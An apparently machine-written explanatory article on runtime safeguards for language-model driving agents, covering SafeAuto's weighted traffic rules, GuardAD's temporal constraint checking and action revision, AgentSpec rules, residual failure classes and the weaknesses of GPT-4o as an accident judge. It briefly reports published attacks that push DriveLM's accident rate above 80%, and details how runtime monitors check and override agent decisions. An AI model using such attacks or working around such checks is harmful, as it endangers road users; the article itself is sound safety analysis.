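# Failures That Remain in Language-Model Driving Agents After Runtime Safeguards, and How to Address Them

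## Driving agents built on language models, and the checks around them

A language-model driving agent is a driving system in which a language model, usually one that also takes images as input, chooses the car's manoeuvre or trajectory. Researchers call the car that the agent drives the ego vehicle, to distinguish it from other traffic.

Most self-driving software divides the job among modules: one detects objects, another predicts where they will move, another plans a path, and a controller turns the path into steering and braking. According to *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), researchers began to leave this design because the hand-built interfaces between modules handle rare scenes poorly and because perception errors grow as they pass from one module to the next. Neural networks that map camera images directly to actions removed these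 interfaces, but people could not tell why the networks chose an action or give them instructions in words.

Language models seemed to solve both problems, and they also have general knowledge that driving data rarely covers. *Dolphins* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a ball that bounces into the road with a child running after it. A human driver expects the danger at once, while a system trained only on driving data may need to see many similar scenes first.

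Language models also produce confident errors. Some developers put the traffic rules in the model's prompt, but Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) consider this insufficient in *SafeAuto*, because a model that hallucinates can still choose an unsafe or illegal action. A runtime safeguard is meant to catch such errors. It checks the agent's proposed action while the car is driving and can accept, reject or change it.

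### From camera image to brake

For example, the ego vehicle approaches an ordinary urban junction at 50 km/h with the route instruction "turn right". A cyclist ahead in the same lane is moving more slowly, so the gap between them is shrinking.

Hu and colleagues list the inputs an agent can use to make a decision: sensor data (for example, from six to eight cameras and sometimes laser scans), a top-down picture of the surroundings fused from those sensors, the instruction as text, and the car's own state, such as its speed and steering angle. They write the decision as a = H(F(x)), where x is all of that input, F is the vision-language model, and H is the "action head" that turns the model's output into an action a. *GUARDAD* (Zhang, Yue and colleagues, 2026), which presents a runtime safeguard of the same name, also includes a short history in the input. The agent takes the last few images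 and instructions, assigns a probability to each possible action, and outputs the most probable one.

What happens inside F is easiest to follow in *DriveLM* (Sima, Renz and colleagues, 2023), where the model answers a series of linked questions on the way to a trajectory. At the junction, it might answer that there is a cyclist ahead, that the cyclist will still be in the car's path in a few seconds, that braking is safe but keeping speed is not, and that the car should therefore slow down and steer right. The last answer is a list of waypoints, the positions the car should reach at fixed time intervals.

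Earlier answers become context for later questions, so an early mistake about the cyclist can affect every later answer, including the waypoints. The evidence that this readable chain of answers improves the decision is mixed. On recorded scenes from nuScenes, a public driving dataset, the agent picked the right behaviour label in 57.49% of cases with all its earlier answers as context and in 61.45% without any. On scenes from Waymo, a different dataset with a camera set-up that the model had not trained on, the full context helped (39.73% against 35.70%).

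The behaviour label is coarse. DriveLM has five speed levels and five steering levels, so it must describe anything the car might do at the junction with one of 25 combinations.

The agent must then turn words into numbers, but a language model outputs tokens, the word fragments in its vocabulary. DriveLM divides the range of possible coordinates into 256 bins and gives each bin its own token. SafeAuto has the model write the numbers as ordinary text, for instance a speed of 2.69 and a course of 0.00, which software then translates into control commands. The model predicts each of these numbers digit by digit. When Zhang and colleagues trained a model for SafeAuto in the standard way and sampled 200 speed predictions for one scene, the predictions formed two separate peaks instead of clustering around the true value, and they had to change the training objective to get a single bell shape.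 *DriveVLA-W0* (Li, Shang and colleagues, 2025) uses a tokenizer that compresses a whole trajectory into a few tokens (5.6 on average on NAVSIM, a driving benchmark) and a matching decoder that converts them into waypoints.

A controller then computes the steering angle, throttle and brake the car needs to follow the waypoints. Some agents skip the waypoints and output those three values directly.

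The car keeps moving while all of this happens. Sima and colleagues measured DriveLM's agent at 0.16 frames per second, or about 6.25 seconds per decision. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 87 metres in that time. Newer designs are much faster. Li and colleagues report 74.3 milliseconds for their fastest version, or about one metre of travel at the same speed, but they measured it on an Nvidia H200, a data-centre chip that a car would not normally carry.

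### Three jobs for the language model

In DriveLM and Dolphins, the language model is a high-level planner that names a behaviour for a downstream component to carry out. Ma and colleagues present Dolphins as a conversational assistant that takes video, a text instruction and recent control signals, and plans behaviours to complement the existing driving system. Neither system is only a high-level planner. Dolphins also predicts the speed and turning angle for the next second, DriveLM goes on to produce a trajectory, and Hu and colleagues class DriveLM among the models that output actions directly. But both systems name a manoeuvre, such as "slow down", that a safeguard can check.

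A vision-language-action model outputs the trajectory directly. DriveVLA-W0, for example, takes the instruction, front-camera images and its own past actions, and returns waypoints. It does not have to state a manoeuvre, so a safeguard must infer from the waypoints whether the car is about to slow for a cyclist.

In some designs, a conventional system drives and the language model supervises it. Strictly speaking, such a car has no language-model driving agent, but its results often appear in the same discussions. *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles* (Runwal, Gajare and colleagues, 2026) proposes running a compressed vision-language model once or twice a second beside the main control loop. When the model detects a hazard that depends on context, it triggers a handoff to a fail-safe. *Can VLMs Unlock Semantic Anomaly Detection?* (2025) similarly distinguishes models that drive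 from models that interpret the scene, and uses scene interpretation as a safety net while the car is moving.

In *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies*, Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues (2026) describe a monitor that uses a vision-language model to predict from video what the scene requires, then compares that prediction with how the car moved. The monitor classified 83.0% of 235 generated clips correctly, catching 77% of the anomalous ones and raising a false alarm on 12% of the normal ones.

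Supervision can also mean setting limits in advance. In *VLM-CASE* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a language model labels the road surface, weather, time of day and lighting every two seconds. A fixed mapping converts the labels into friction and visibility values, which set limits on a conventional controller's braking and steering. The controller runs 20 times a second, so each set of labels applies to about 40 control steps.

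Some designs give the model a role between supervising and driving. *VLMPlanner* (Tang and Lin, 2025), for example, uses a vision-language model to guide a separate real-time planner.

Evidence about one of these roles does not automatically transfer to another. VLM-CASE completed every one of its simulated trials, which is encouraging for the two tasks Yang and colleagues studied, lane keeping and car following in bad weather. The trials provide almost no evidence about whether a language model should decide when to turn right behind a cyclist, because the language model in VLM-CASE never makes that decision. The 83.0% figure from Adejumo and colleagues does not estimate how often a planner chooses well, since recognising a bad manoeuvre in a finished clip is a different task from picking a good one in time. The consequences of an error also differ, because a conventional planner is still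 driving and may cope if a supervisor misses a hazard, whereas the proposed action is already wrong if the agent misses it. DriveLM, Dolphins and DriveVLA-W0 are research systems, so their results are not results about production vehicles.

### What a safeguard checks

The older safeguards work on physical quantities. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formal distance rules, triggers braking when the car comes closer to another road user than the rules allow. Control barrier functions keep the car's state inside a region that its engineers define as safe. A Simplex switch hands control from an unverified controller to a simpler, verified one. *Causal Scene Narration* (2026) points out that all of these act on distances and velocities and were not designed to detect when a model misreads a direction or hallucinates an object.

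Logic-based safeguards such as SafeAuto and GuardAD work with predicates, which are true-or-false statements about the scene or the action, such as "a cyclist is approaching in front" or "the ego vehicle decelerates". Grounding a predicate means deciding from sensor data whether it is true. Rules connect the predicates. For example, GuardAD has a rule that if a cyclist is approaching in front, the ego vehicle should decelerate or stop.

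At the junction, the perception software detects the cyclist in the region straight ahead and registers that they are getting closer. This makes the cyclist predicate true, so the rule applies. If the agent proposes to hold its speed and turn, the safeguard detects a violation, because the rule requires the agent to decelerate or stop.

The simplest response is post-hoc filtering, in which the safeguard accepts, blocks or replaces an action only after the agent has proposed it. Here it might replace "hold speed" with "stop". GuardAD, by Zhang and colleagues, uses a gentler response. It adds the violated rule to the agent's prompt and has the agent choose again.

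A residual failure is an unsafe outcome that still occurs with the safeguard switched on. The term applies whether the agent, the safeguard or something between them went wrong.

### Recorded roads and simulated ones

Open-loop testing grades the agent's answers on recorded scenes, which don't change in response to its choices. Sima and colleagues tested DriveLM only this way, and they warn that giving a model the car's own motion as input can raise open-loop scores without a matching improvement on real roads.

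In closed-loop testing, usually run in a simulator such as CARLA, each action the agent takes changes the situation it faces next. If it brakes too late for a cyclist, it will be closer to the cyclist when it makes its next decision.

The two kinds of test can give very different impressions of the same safeguard. In the GuardAD study, Zhang and colleagues first gave a DriveLM model accident-prone scenes and had the language model GPT-4o judge whether each answer would lead to an accident. The safeguard reduced the judged accident rate from 64.13% to 35.61%. In the CARLA driving simulator, it raised the share of routes that a DriveLM model completed successfully from 8.46% to 12.32%. These results are consistent, since a failed route need not involve a crash, but the model still failed on about seven routes in eight with the safeguard on.

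### Four places where a failure gets through

Zhang and colleagues also sorted the failures that remained. Traffic-rule violations and sudden moves by other road users had a class each, and these are the cases that rules and predicates suit best. The rest fell into unsafe decisions by the ego vehicle itself and a mixed class whose examples are grounding errors, ambiguous instructions and mismatches in parsing the action. On the decision path, these failures enter at four points, and the junction has room for all of them:

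- The instruction: "turn right" fits both a side street just before the junction and the main road at it, and a late switch from one to the other takes the car across the cyclist's line (instruction ambiguity).
- The scene symbols: the perception software registers the cyclist as moving away, the rule never applies, and the safeguard passes "hold speed" as harmless (a predicate grounding error).
- The agent's judgement: it chooses to decelerate, which satisfies the rule, but sheds so little speed that the car still runs up behind the cyclist (an ego decision error, meaning an unsafe action that breaks no explicit traffic rule and that no sudden move by another road user triggered).
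- The output translation: the model's text is "slow down for the cyclist", the safeguard approves the text, and the numbers that reach the controller keep the car at its old speed (an action parsing mismatch).

In each case the rule check can work as its designers intended and still leave the cyclist in danger, so writing more rules of the same kind may not help much. Some researchers have started to build monitors for particular gaps. *Causal Scene Narration* includes one that checks for conflicts of direction as the car approaches a junction. In *Drive the Thoughts* (2026), a second model scores whether a driving model's written reasoning agrees with its trajectory. The best-performing version also received evidence about where the trajectory lies relative to the lanes.

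## How a runtime safeguard checks and revises a decision

SafeAuto and GuardAD both check a proposed action by applying rules to predicates, but they compute different things from the rules, and GuardAD also looks back in time. (The two teams share a surname and little else: Jiawei Zhang's group built SafeAuto, and Tianyuan Zhang's group built GuardAD.)

### Traffic rules with weights

For SafeAuto, Zhang and colleagues took their traffic rules from the California Driver Handbook. They had GPT-4o rewrite each passage in a fixed "when this, do that" form and then translate it into first-order logic, a formal language for statements about objects. One of the resulting rules is, in its simplest form:

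StopSign(x) ⟹ Stop(x) ∨ Decelerate(x)

Here x is the current driving scene, ⟹ means "implies" and ∨ means "or". If there is a stop sign, the car should stop or decelerate.

Ordinary logic treats a rule like this as absolute, but traffic rules have exceptions, and two rules can conflict so that no action satisfies both. SafeAuto therefore uses a Markov logic network, a method for combining first-order logic with probability that Richardson and Domingos introduced in *Markov Logic Networks* (2006). Each formula has a weight. A situation that breaks a formula becomes less probable rather than impossible, and a larger weight lowers its probability more. A very large weight makes a rule nearly absolute, as *Improving the Accuracy and Efficiency of MAP Inference for Markov Logic* (2012) points out.

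The network assigns a probability to each "possible world", meaning one complete assignment of true or false to all the predicates:

P(X) = (1/Z) · exp( Σ_f w_f · Σ_a φ_f(a) )

- X is the possible world.
- f runs over the formulas, and w_f is the weight of formula f.
- a runs over the ways to fill in the formula's variables with actual objects or scenes.
- φ_f(a) is 1 if the formula is true for that choice and 0 if it is false, so the inner sum counts how many times the formula holds.
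- Z is the total of the exponential term over all possible worlds. Dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1.

If two worlds differ only in that one satisfies a rule of weight 2 and the other breaks it once, the first is e² (about 7.4) times as probable.

SafeAuto divides its predicates into observed and unobserved ones. The observed predicates, whose truth values are known when the check begins, cover the lights and signs that an object detector finds in the video, the car's recent motion, and the action the agent has just proposed. The unobserved predicates are the actions the car could take, such as Stop(x) or TurnLeft(x). The safeguard finds the most probable combination of unobserved predicates (U) given the observed ones (O), which Zhang and colleagues write as U* = argmax P(U | O). This takes little computation because there are few combinations to compare. The version for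 the DriveLM dataset has four speeds and three directions, which give 12 combinations.

The agent's proposal and the safeguard's recommendation have separate predicates, and a formula links each pair. For example, MLLMAccelerate(x) ⟹ Accelerate(x) means that if the agent proposes to accelerate, the car should accelerate. This formula also has a weight, so the safeguard weighs the agent's proposal against the traffic rules. Suppose the agent proposes to accelerate at a red light, the linking formula has a weight of 1.5, and the red-light rule has a weight of 3 (both numbers are illustrative). Accelerating breaks the red-light rule, and not accelerating breaks the linking formula. Not accelerating is then e^(3 − 1.5), or about 4.5, times as probable as accelerating. If the two weights were swapped, accelerating would be about 4.5 times as probable as not accelerating.

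Zhang and colleagues learned the weights from recorded driving and from simulated combinations of predicates, which added dangerous situations that the recordings lacked. On BDD-X, a dataset of driving videos with written descriptions of what the car does, the red-light rule received the highest weight.

The network cannot replace the agent. Only 10 of its 35 formulas for BDD-X are traffic rules, and the rest connect the recommended action to the car's recent motion or to the agent's proposal. When Zhang and colleagues removed the predicates for the agent's proposal, accuracy in naming the correct action fell from 92.18% to 49.88%.

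If the network's answer contradicts the agent's, SafeAuto changes the question and prompts the agent again. On BDD-X, it adds a suggestion such as "The ego vehicle should stop". The DriveLM questions are multiple-choice, so SafeAuto deletes the options that conflict with the network's answer and the agent chooses from the rest.

SafeAuto's rule check reduced the share of predicted actions that violated traffic rules from 5.90% to 4.50% on BDD-X, and from 1.03% to 0.75% on DriveLM. Other parts of SafeAuto contributed more on BDD-X. A new training loss for numbers and the retrieval of similar past drives had already lowered the violation rate from the unmodified model's 11.64% to 5.90%. Some violations remain after the check because the rules are soft, so other formulas can outweigh them, and because on BDD-X the agent still writes the final answer and can ignore the check's suggestion.

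SafeAuto has a more basic limitation in the case of the cyclist at the junction, because it has no formulas about cyclists or pedestrians. It has a predicate for a pedestrian-crossing sign, but no formula uses it.

### Constraints that build up over several steps

GuardAD, by Zhang and colleagues, adds other road users and a short memory. At each step, perception software takes the front camera image and detects the vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists in it. It estimates where each one is relative to the car and how it is moving. These estimates and the agent's proposed action determine the truth values of four families of predicates:

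- Action predicates describe what the ego vehicle is doing or intends to do, for example Decelerate.
- Environment predicates describe lights and signs, for example Solid_Red_Light.
- Target-existence predicates record whether a road user is in a particular region around the car, for example Front_Left_Region_Vehicle_Exists.
- Target-motion predicates record how a road user is moving, for example Front_Center_Bicycle_Away.

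Rule templates turn the predicates into constraints. Each template pairs a list of predicates with a constraint, which becomes active if every predicate on the list is true for some detected road user. For example, an approaching cyclist in front activates the constraint "decelerate or stop". Zhang and colleagues write Z_t for the set of constraints active at time step t. This step is deterministic, so the same predicates always activate the same constraints.

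Probability comes in at the next stage, which uses the constraints from the last n steps. In the main experiments n is 4. GuardAD has a set of weighted temporal rules, each of which connects a pattern in those steps to a constraint that should be active now:

p(Ẑ_t | Z_{t−4}, …, Z_{t−1}) ∝ exp( Σ_k w_k · f_k )

Ẑ_t is a candidate for the refined set of constraints, w_k is the weight of temporal rule k, and f_k counts how often that rule holds across the candidate and the four earlier steps. The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so the values still need scaling to add up to 1. "Markovian" refers to the assumption that anything before those four steps makes no difference.

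GuardAD uses the same kind of formula as SafeAuto, but it computes the probability of each set of constraints rather than the probability of each action. The proposed action then either satisfies the constraints or doesn't.

Zhang and colleagues describe the formula as a way to refine the current state, but it uses only the four earlier steps, not the current image. If the formula is taken literally, a cyclist who first appears in the current image could not affect the verdict until the next step. The software may well use the current image anyway.

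The violation test sets δ_t to 1 if the proposed action breaks at least one constraint in Ẑ_t. Otherwise, δ_t is 0 and the agent's action stands. If δ_t is 1, GPT-4o puts the violated constraint into words, for example "Red light detected. Only actions that stop or decelerate are allowed." In a step called action revision, GuardAD adds this text to the agent's instructions and queries the agent again with the same images and decoding settings. The equations contain one revision and no check of the revised answer.

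GuardAD never changes the agent's weights or needs to see inside it. Zhang and colleagues could therefore attach it to three different agents.

### The cyclist in numbers

At the junction, the agent proposes "keep speed" behind the slower cyclist. Suppose the perception software registered the cyclist as approaching at three of the last four steps, but missed the cyclist three steps ago because a parked van was in the way. The constraint "decelerate or stop" was therefore active at only those three steps.

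GuardAD has to decide whether the constraint applies now. The rules and weights in this table are illustrative, not GuardAD's own. The last two columns show how many times each rule holds under each possible answer.

| Temporal rule | Weight | Constraint applies now | Constraint does not apply now |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the constraint was active at an earlier step, it applies now (one test for each of the four steps) | 0.8 | 4 | 1 |
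| If the constraint was inactive at an earlier step, it does not apply now (one test for each of the four steps) | 0.5 | 3 | 4 |
| If the constraint was active at both of the last two steps, it applies now (one test) | 1.2 | 1 | 0 |
| Weighted total | | 5.9 | 2.8 |

In logic, an "if A, then B" rule fails only when A is true and B is false. The first rule therefore holds at all four steps if the constraint applies now. If the constraint doesn't apply now, the rule fails at the three steps where the constraint was active and holds only at the step where the van hid the cyclist.

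The exponentials of the two totals are e^5.9 ≈ 365 and e^2.8 ≈ 16.4. Dividing each by their sum gives a probability of about 96% that the constraint applies and 4% that it doesn't. GuardAD uses the more probable answer, so it treats the constraint as applying. "Keep speed" is neither decelerating nor stopping, so δ_t is 1 and the agent has to choose again.

The memory helps here because a safeguard that checked only the image showing the van would have found no active constraint and accepted "keep speed".

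Suppose instead that the software first detected the cyclist at the most recent step, perhaps because the cyclist has just pulled out from behind the van. With the same rules and weights, the totals are 4.9 and 5.6, and the probability that the constraint applies is only 33%, so the safeguard allows "Keep speed". Engineers could raise the weights so that one detection is enough to apply the constraint, but then one false detection would also make the car brake.

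### What GuardAD achieved

Zhang and colleagues tested GuardAD in accident-prone scenes from VRU-Accident, a benchmark built from accidents involving vulnerable road users such as pedestrians and cyclists. They ran each experiment ten times, and the table gives the average accident rates as judged by GPT-4o.

| Agent | No safeguard | With SafeAuto | With GuardAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| DriveLM | 64.13% | 56.14% | 35.61% |
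| Dolphins | 89.33% | 67.17% | 32.50% |
| EM-VLM4AD | 53.92% | 50.01% | 43.05% |

The average reduction with GuardAD was 32.07 percentage points, but it varied widely between agents. Dolphins went from the worst of the three agents to the best, while EM-VLM4AD, a small model designed for efficiency, improved by only 10.87 points. One possible reason is that action revision depends on how well the agent uses the extra sentence in its prompt, and a small model may use it badly. Zhang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

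GPT-4o both wrote the corrections and judged the results in these experiments, so it might favour answers that follow its own wording. Zhang and colleagues repeated the scoring with a different judge, Qwen-3, which makes this less of a concern. With Qwen-3, DriveLM's accident rate fell from 81.28% to 32.80%, Dolphins' from 92.35% to 41.44%, and EM-VLM4AD's from 56.33% to 49.09%. The direction is the same for every agent, but DriveLM's initial accident rate differed by 17 points between the two judges, so the relative improvement is probably more trustworthy than any of the absolute rates.

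The comparison with SafeAuto is a little unfair, because the benchmark is about road users for whom SafeAuto has no rules. A test with parts of GuardAD switched off better shows where the improvement comes from. DriveLM's accident rate was 48.32% with only the predicates for traffic rules and the ego vehicle, 53.47% with only the predicates for other road users, and 35.61% with the full GuardAD, which uses both. The memory also helped, though GuardAD still did better than SafeAuto when n was 1.

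A version that forced a stop after every violation had even fewer judged accidents, but it also made the agent's driving answers worse.

The gain was smaller on ordinary driving questions, where GPT-4o's score for DriveLM's answers rose from 58.39% to 61.36%. The safeguard therefore did no visible harm when the scene was not dangerous.

Zhang and colleagues also used three published attacks to mislead DriveLM. Its accident rate rose to between 81% and 83% without a safeguard, and to between 51% and 53% with GuardAD. These figures call for some caution because every rate under attack, for every safeguard, is a whole number of percentage points above the rate without an attack, which is strange for averages measured to two decimal places.

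In another test, an experienced driver operated a real vehicle connected to the CARLA simulator while a simulated pedestrian ran into the lane. The driver hit the pedestrian in 35% of 20 trials. Zhang and colleagues then gave the recorded scenes to DriveLM, which had a collision rate of 65% alone and 40% with GuardAD. Over 20 trials, the safeguarded agent had only one more collision than the human driver. The scoring was also generous to the safeguard, because it counted a stop command at any time in the 2.5 seconds before the recorded collision as a success, whether or not the car could still have stopped.

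The car keeps moving while a safeguard checks a decision. On a server with eight Nvidia A800 chips, GuardAD increased DriveLM's average time per decision from 1.36 to 1.77 seconds. At 50 km/h, this increases the distance the car travels during a decision from about 19 to 25 metres. For Dolphins, the average time rose from 2.75 to 3.54 seconds, and the distance from about 38 to 49 metres. SafeAuto took about as long as GuardAD, averaging 1.79 seconds with DriveLM and 3.49 with Dolphins. Zhang and colleagues reported no times for EM-VLM4AD.

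These averages include decisions that needed no revision. When the car is heading for danger and GuardAD revises the decision, the agent must run twice. If the second run takes as long as the first, DriveLM needs at least 2.7 seconds, or 38 metres of travel, not counting the time GPT-4o takes to write the correction.

The Dolphins figures are hard to reconcile with this. GuardAD lowered the judged accident rate by 57 percentage points, so it must have revised answers in more than half of the cases, yet the average time increased by only 29%. Perhaps the second pass is much faster than the first, or each case includes several decisions and most needed no revision.

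### Rules with a trigger, a condition and a response

A safeguard can use rules without probabilities. *AGENTSPEC* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) gives developers a small language for writing such rules for many kinds of agents. Each rule has a trigger (an event that starts the check), zero or more conditions that must all be true, and one or more responses. The response can be to stop the agent, ask a person, carry out a fixed action, or have the language model reconsider, which is the only response that resembles GuardAD's action revision.

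For example, one driving rule checks for a vehicle less than 10 metres ahead whenever the scene changes. If there is one, the rule sets the following distance to 10 metres, the yielding distance to 15 and the overtaking distance to 20. It also changes how the car stops for obstacles. Reading the rule is enough to tell when it will apply and what it will do, which is much harder to tell from dozens of learned weights.

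Wang and colleagues tested the driving rules on Apollo, Baidu's self-driving software. The rules change the settings of Apollo's motion planner before it produces a path, so no language model proposes manoeuvres in this experiment. With hand-written rules, the car complied in 100% of runs across eight scenarios, which included entering a junction on a red light and driving too fast in fog or rain. But the rules and the scenarios both came from FixDrive, an earlier project on repairing self-driving behaviour. The result therefore shows that AgentSpec can express and enforce known fixes for known problems, but it is weak evidence about situations the rule writers did not anticipate.

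Writing rules by hand is slow, so Wang and colleagues also had o1, an OpenAI language model, generate them from the traffic laws without any example scenarios. These rules prevented violations in five of the eight scenarios. The generated rule failed in both traffic-light scenarios because it did not specify the right response to the light. In the scenario with fog or rain, the rule limited the car's speed only in the fast lane, so the car could still break the limit in the other lanes.

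Some of the generated rules that passed were also crude. To prevent collisions, o1 wrote a rule that makes the car stop suddenly whenever an obstacle is within five metres. At 50 km/h, a car needs roughly 12 metres to stop even under hard braking. The rule might work in slow traffic, but the hand-written version is clearly better because it adjusts distances earlier.

AgentSpec itself is fast. It took 1.42 milliseconds on average to read a rule, and checking the rule's conditions took 2.83 milliseconds for agents that run code and 1.11 milliseconds for household robots. Wang and colleagues gave no separate figure for driving. A fixed response adds little time, but asking a language model to reconsider adds however long the model takes to answer. The figures also exclude the time perception software takes to detect the vehicle ahead.

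### What the check takes for granted

A safeguard of this kind protects the cyclist only if several other things go right:

- The predicates must be true. For SafeAuto, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the detector for lights and signs on a dataset with 23 minutes and 25 seconds of driving footage from two neighbourhoods of San Diego, which is unlikely to contain a snow-covered stop sign. In the GuardAD paper, Zhang and colleagues list errors in perception as a cause of failures that the safeguard cannot resolve.
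- The rules must cover the situation. In SafeAuto's rules for the DriveLM dataset, a solid red light forbids only driving "fast". An agent that proposes to drive through the light at normal speed breaks no rule.
- The safeguard must read the proposed action correctly. SafeAuto uses GPT-4o to convert the agent's free text into predicates on BDD-X and a fixed table on DriveLM. In that table, "slightly steering to the left" counts as going straight, so a slow drift across a solid white line on the left passes the rule against turning left there.
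- The agent must be able to produce a better answer when asked again. GuardAD queries the model that has just made the mistake and gives it one more piece of text. AgentSpec can avoid this dependence with a fixed response, and *AutoAgent0* (2026) describes a system that plans a recovery trajectory of its own when no proposal passes, using feedback from the rule check to adjust it.

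## Measuring which failures remain

To find out which failures remain after GuardAD, Zhang and colleagues sorted the failures of one agent, DriveLM, on the accident scenes in VRU-Accident. They assigned each answer that would have led to an accident to exactly one of four classes: rule violations, failures triggered by another road user's sudden move, ego decision errors, and "others", which includes grounding errors, ambiguous instructions and parsing mismatches. An answer that broke a traffic rule counted as a rule violation even if it also fitted another class.

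| Class | No safeguard | With SafeAuto | With GuardAD | Change with GuardAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule violations | 1,395 | 617 | 369 | −74% |
| Triggered by other participants | 1,316 | 1,178 | 451 | −66% |
| Ego decision errors | 1,302 | 1,363 | 1,055 | −19% |
| Others | 2,400 | 2,456 | 1,685 | −30% |
| Total | 6,413 | 5,614 | 3,560 | −44% |

Ego decision errors and the "others" category together made up 58% of the failures without a safeguard and 77% with GuardAD. The counts correspond to about 10,000 judged answers, so DriveLM would still have an accident rate of about 27% even if GuardAD removed every remaining rule violation and every accident triggered by someone else.

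With SafeAuto, both of these classes grew slightly. The safeguard may not have caused any new errors, because a scene that includes a rule violation is counted only in that class. Suppose an agent runs a red light and also follows a cyclist too closely. If the safeguard corrects the red light but the car still hits the cyclist, the scene moves from the rule violation class to the ego decision error class. GuardAD's figures have the same problem, so GuardAD may have fixed more than 19% of the original ego decision errors while other scenes moved into the class. A table listing each scene's class with and without the safeguard would show how many scenes moved.

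The "others" class is the largest in every column, and Zhang and colleagues do not divide it further, so the separate shares of grounding errors, ambiguous instructions and parsing mismatches are unknown in this study. An engineer could not tell from these counts whether to improve the object detector or the parser first. The column without a safeguard is particularly hard to interpret. DriveLM on its own has no predicates, so strictly speaking it cannot make a predicate grounding error, yet it has 2,400 failures in this class. Either "grounding error" covers any misreading of the scene, or much of the class consists of other kinds of failure.

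### How many cases stand behind the counts

The table's column totals equal 10,000 times GPT-4o's accident rate, to within one. Each experiment had ten runs, so the table probably pools ten passes over about 1,000 cases. Without a safeguard, DriveLM's accident rate had a standard deviation of 0.13 percentage points between runs, or roughly one case in 1,000. The repeats therefore add very little information, because they mostly contain the same failures.

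With 1,000 cases, the overall fall from 64% to 36% is far too large to be due to chance. The fall in ego decision errors, from about 130 cases per 1,000 without the safeguard to 106 with it, is less certain. If the two conditions are treated as separate samples, the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a 5.3-percentage-point decrease to a 0.4-point increase. Both conditions used the same scenes, so a scene-by-scene comparison would probably give a narrower interval, but it requires the individual results. SafeAuto's two increases are about six cases per 1,000 each and could easily be noise.

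### Language models as accident judges

All of these counts are based on GPT-4o's verdicts. VRU-Accident consists of dashcam footage of accidents with about 6,000 question-answer pairs, according to the dataset comparison in *CrashSight* (2026). Nobody carries out the agent's answers on the road or in a simulator, so GPT-4o has to judge what would have happened.

That is a hard task for current models. *AUTOPILOT VQA* (2026) describes structured understanding of accident scenes as an open challenge. The benchmark has more than 600 dashcam clips and 6,000 questions on topics such as fault and the behaviour of those involved.

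The GuardAD study used two judges, GPT-4o and Qwen-3, and their disagreement gives some idea of the uncertainty. Their accident rates for DriveLM without a safeguard were 17 percentage points apart, so they must have disagreed about at least 17 cases in every 100. The improvement with GuardAD was 28.5 percentage points by GPT-4o's verdicts and 48.5 by Qwen-3's. Using Qwen-3's verdicts would have added about 1,700 failures to the column without a safeguard, far more than the 247 ego decision errors that GuardAD removed. Only the class "others" contains more failures than that, and nobody knows which classes the extra failures would have joined.

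Researchers can correct for a judge's mistakes if people check a sample of its verdicts. The sample gives the share of real accidents that the judge catches (c) and the share of safe answers that it wrongly flags (f). Then:

true accident rate = (reported rate − f) / (c − f)

An unreliable judge can make a real improvement look smaller than it is. For example, the video monitor by Adejumo and colleagues caught 77% of anomalous clips and flagged 12% of normal ones. If GPT-4o made mistakes at the same rates, DriveLM's true accident rate would be about 80% without GuardAD and 36% with it, an improvement of 44 percentage points instead of the measured 28.5.

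The correction assumes that the judge is equally reliable with and without the safeguard, which may be false. GuardAD's extra sentence pushes the agent towards words like "stop" and "decelerate", and a judge might accept an answer with those words even when the car would stop too late. People should check a sample from each condition separately. Newer models, such as the GPT-6 Astra that *AutoAgent0* uses in some runs to choose recovery manoeuvres, may be better judges, but they would need the same check.

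### What recorded scenes leave out

The test is also open-loop, a weakness that even a perfect judge could not fix. Models can do surprisingly well on open-loop tests without any view of the road. *DriveSafer* (Sural and Rajkumar, 2026) points to small networks with no sensor input that beat leading methods on nuScenes when the only measure was distance from the human driver's path. *Driving on Memory* (2026) compared a camera-based planner with two baselines that had no cameras. The gap between them grew substantially when the benchmark switched to closed-loop driving, even though the planning horizon stayed just as short. After the first step, the models could no longer use the recorded motion of the original car, which reveals a good deal about what its driver was about to do.

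Closed-loop tests can also fail to show whether an agent relies on what it sees. On another benchmark, where episodes last up to 56 seconds, one of the models without cameras scored 32.2%, compared with 36.4% for the camera-based planner. *Driving on Memory* attributes the close result to limited interaction with moving traffic. A useful test needs to include other road users that the agent must see to drive well.

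### GuardAD in the simulator

In closed-loop tests, GuardAD raised DriveLM's route success from 8.46% to 12.32%. This result reflects whether the car gets through safely more directly than the accident rates do. Zhang and colleagues describe it as a relative improvement of 45.60%, which is correct but makes a gain of 3.86 percentage points sound larger than it is.

The test ran on a benchmark from the same group. *Bench2ADVLM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) took 220 standard routes from Bench2Drive, an existing CARLA benchmark, and generated a more dangerous version of each. It lists a success rate of exactly 8.46% for DriveLM on the dangerous routes in one setup, so the GuardAD test probably used those routes. If so, the safeguard increased the number of successful routes from about 19 to 27. If these are separate samples of 220 routes, the 95% interval for the improvement runs from about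 −2 to +10 percentage points. Repeating each route ten times would not narrow the interval much, because repeats do not add new situations.

It is also unclear how much of DriveLM's failure in CARLA comes from its driving decisions. In Bench2ADVLM, a separate language model translates the agent's text into steering, throttle and brake, either by writing the numbers itself or by choosing from a fixed list. On the standard routes, DriveLM's success rate ranged from 5.00% to 10.45% depending only on which translator and method Zhang and colleagues used. When they let DriveLM add a speed to its text (for example, "with speed = 0.5" after "Keep going straight"), its success rate rose from 9.09% to 12.52%. This gain is nearly as large as GuardAD's, although the routes were probably different.

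In Bench2Drive, a route counts as successful only if the car reaches the destination in time and without traffic violations (*DriveDPO*, 2025). The 88% of routes that DriveLM failed with GuardAD could therefore include crashes, red-light violations, wrong turns and cars that stood still. Zhang and colleagues did not classify these failures. On the one route they illustrate, GuardAD prevented a wrong right turn and a collision, but the car stops in one description and drives straight on in the other.

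DriveLM is also a weak driver by current standards. Its driving score on the standard routes, which combines route completion with penalties for violations, was between 37 and 42 out of 100. SimLingo, a newer vision-language driving model, scores 85.1 on Bench2Drive. The comparison favours SimLingo, because models for CARLA benchmarks often train on the scenarios used to test them. Still, an agent that completes most routes probably fails for different reasons from one that completes a tenth of them, so the 77% share may not apply to better agents.

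### Twenty trials with a human driver

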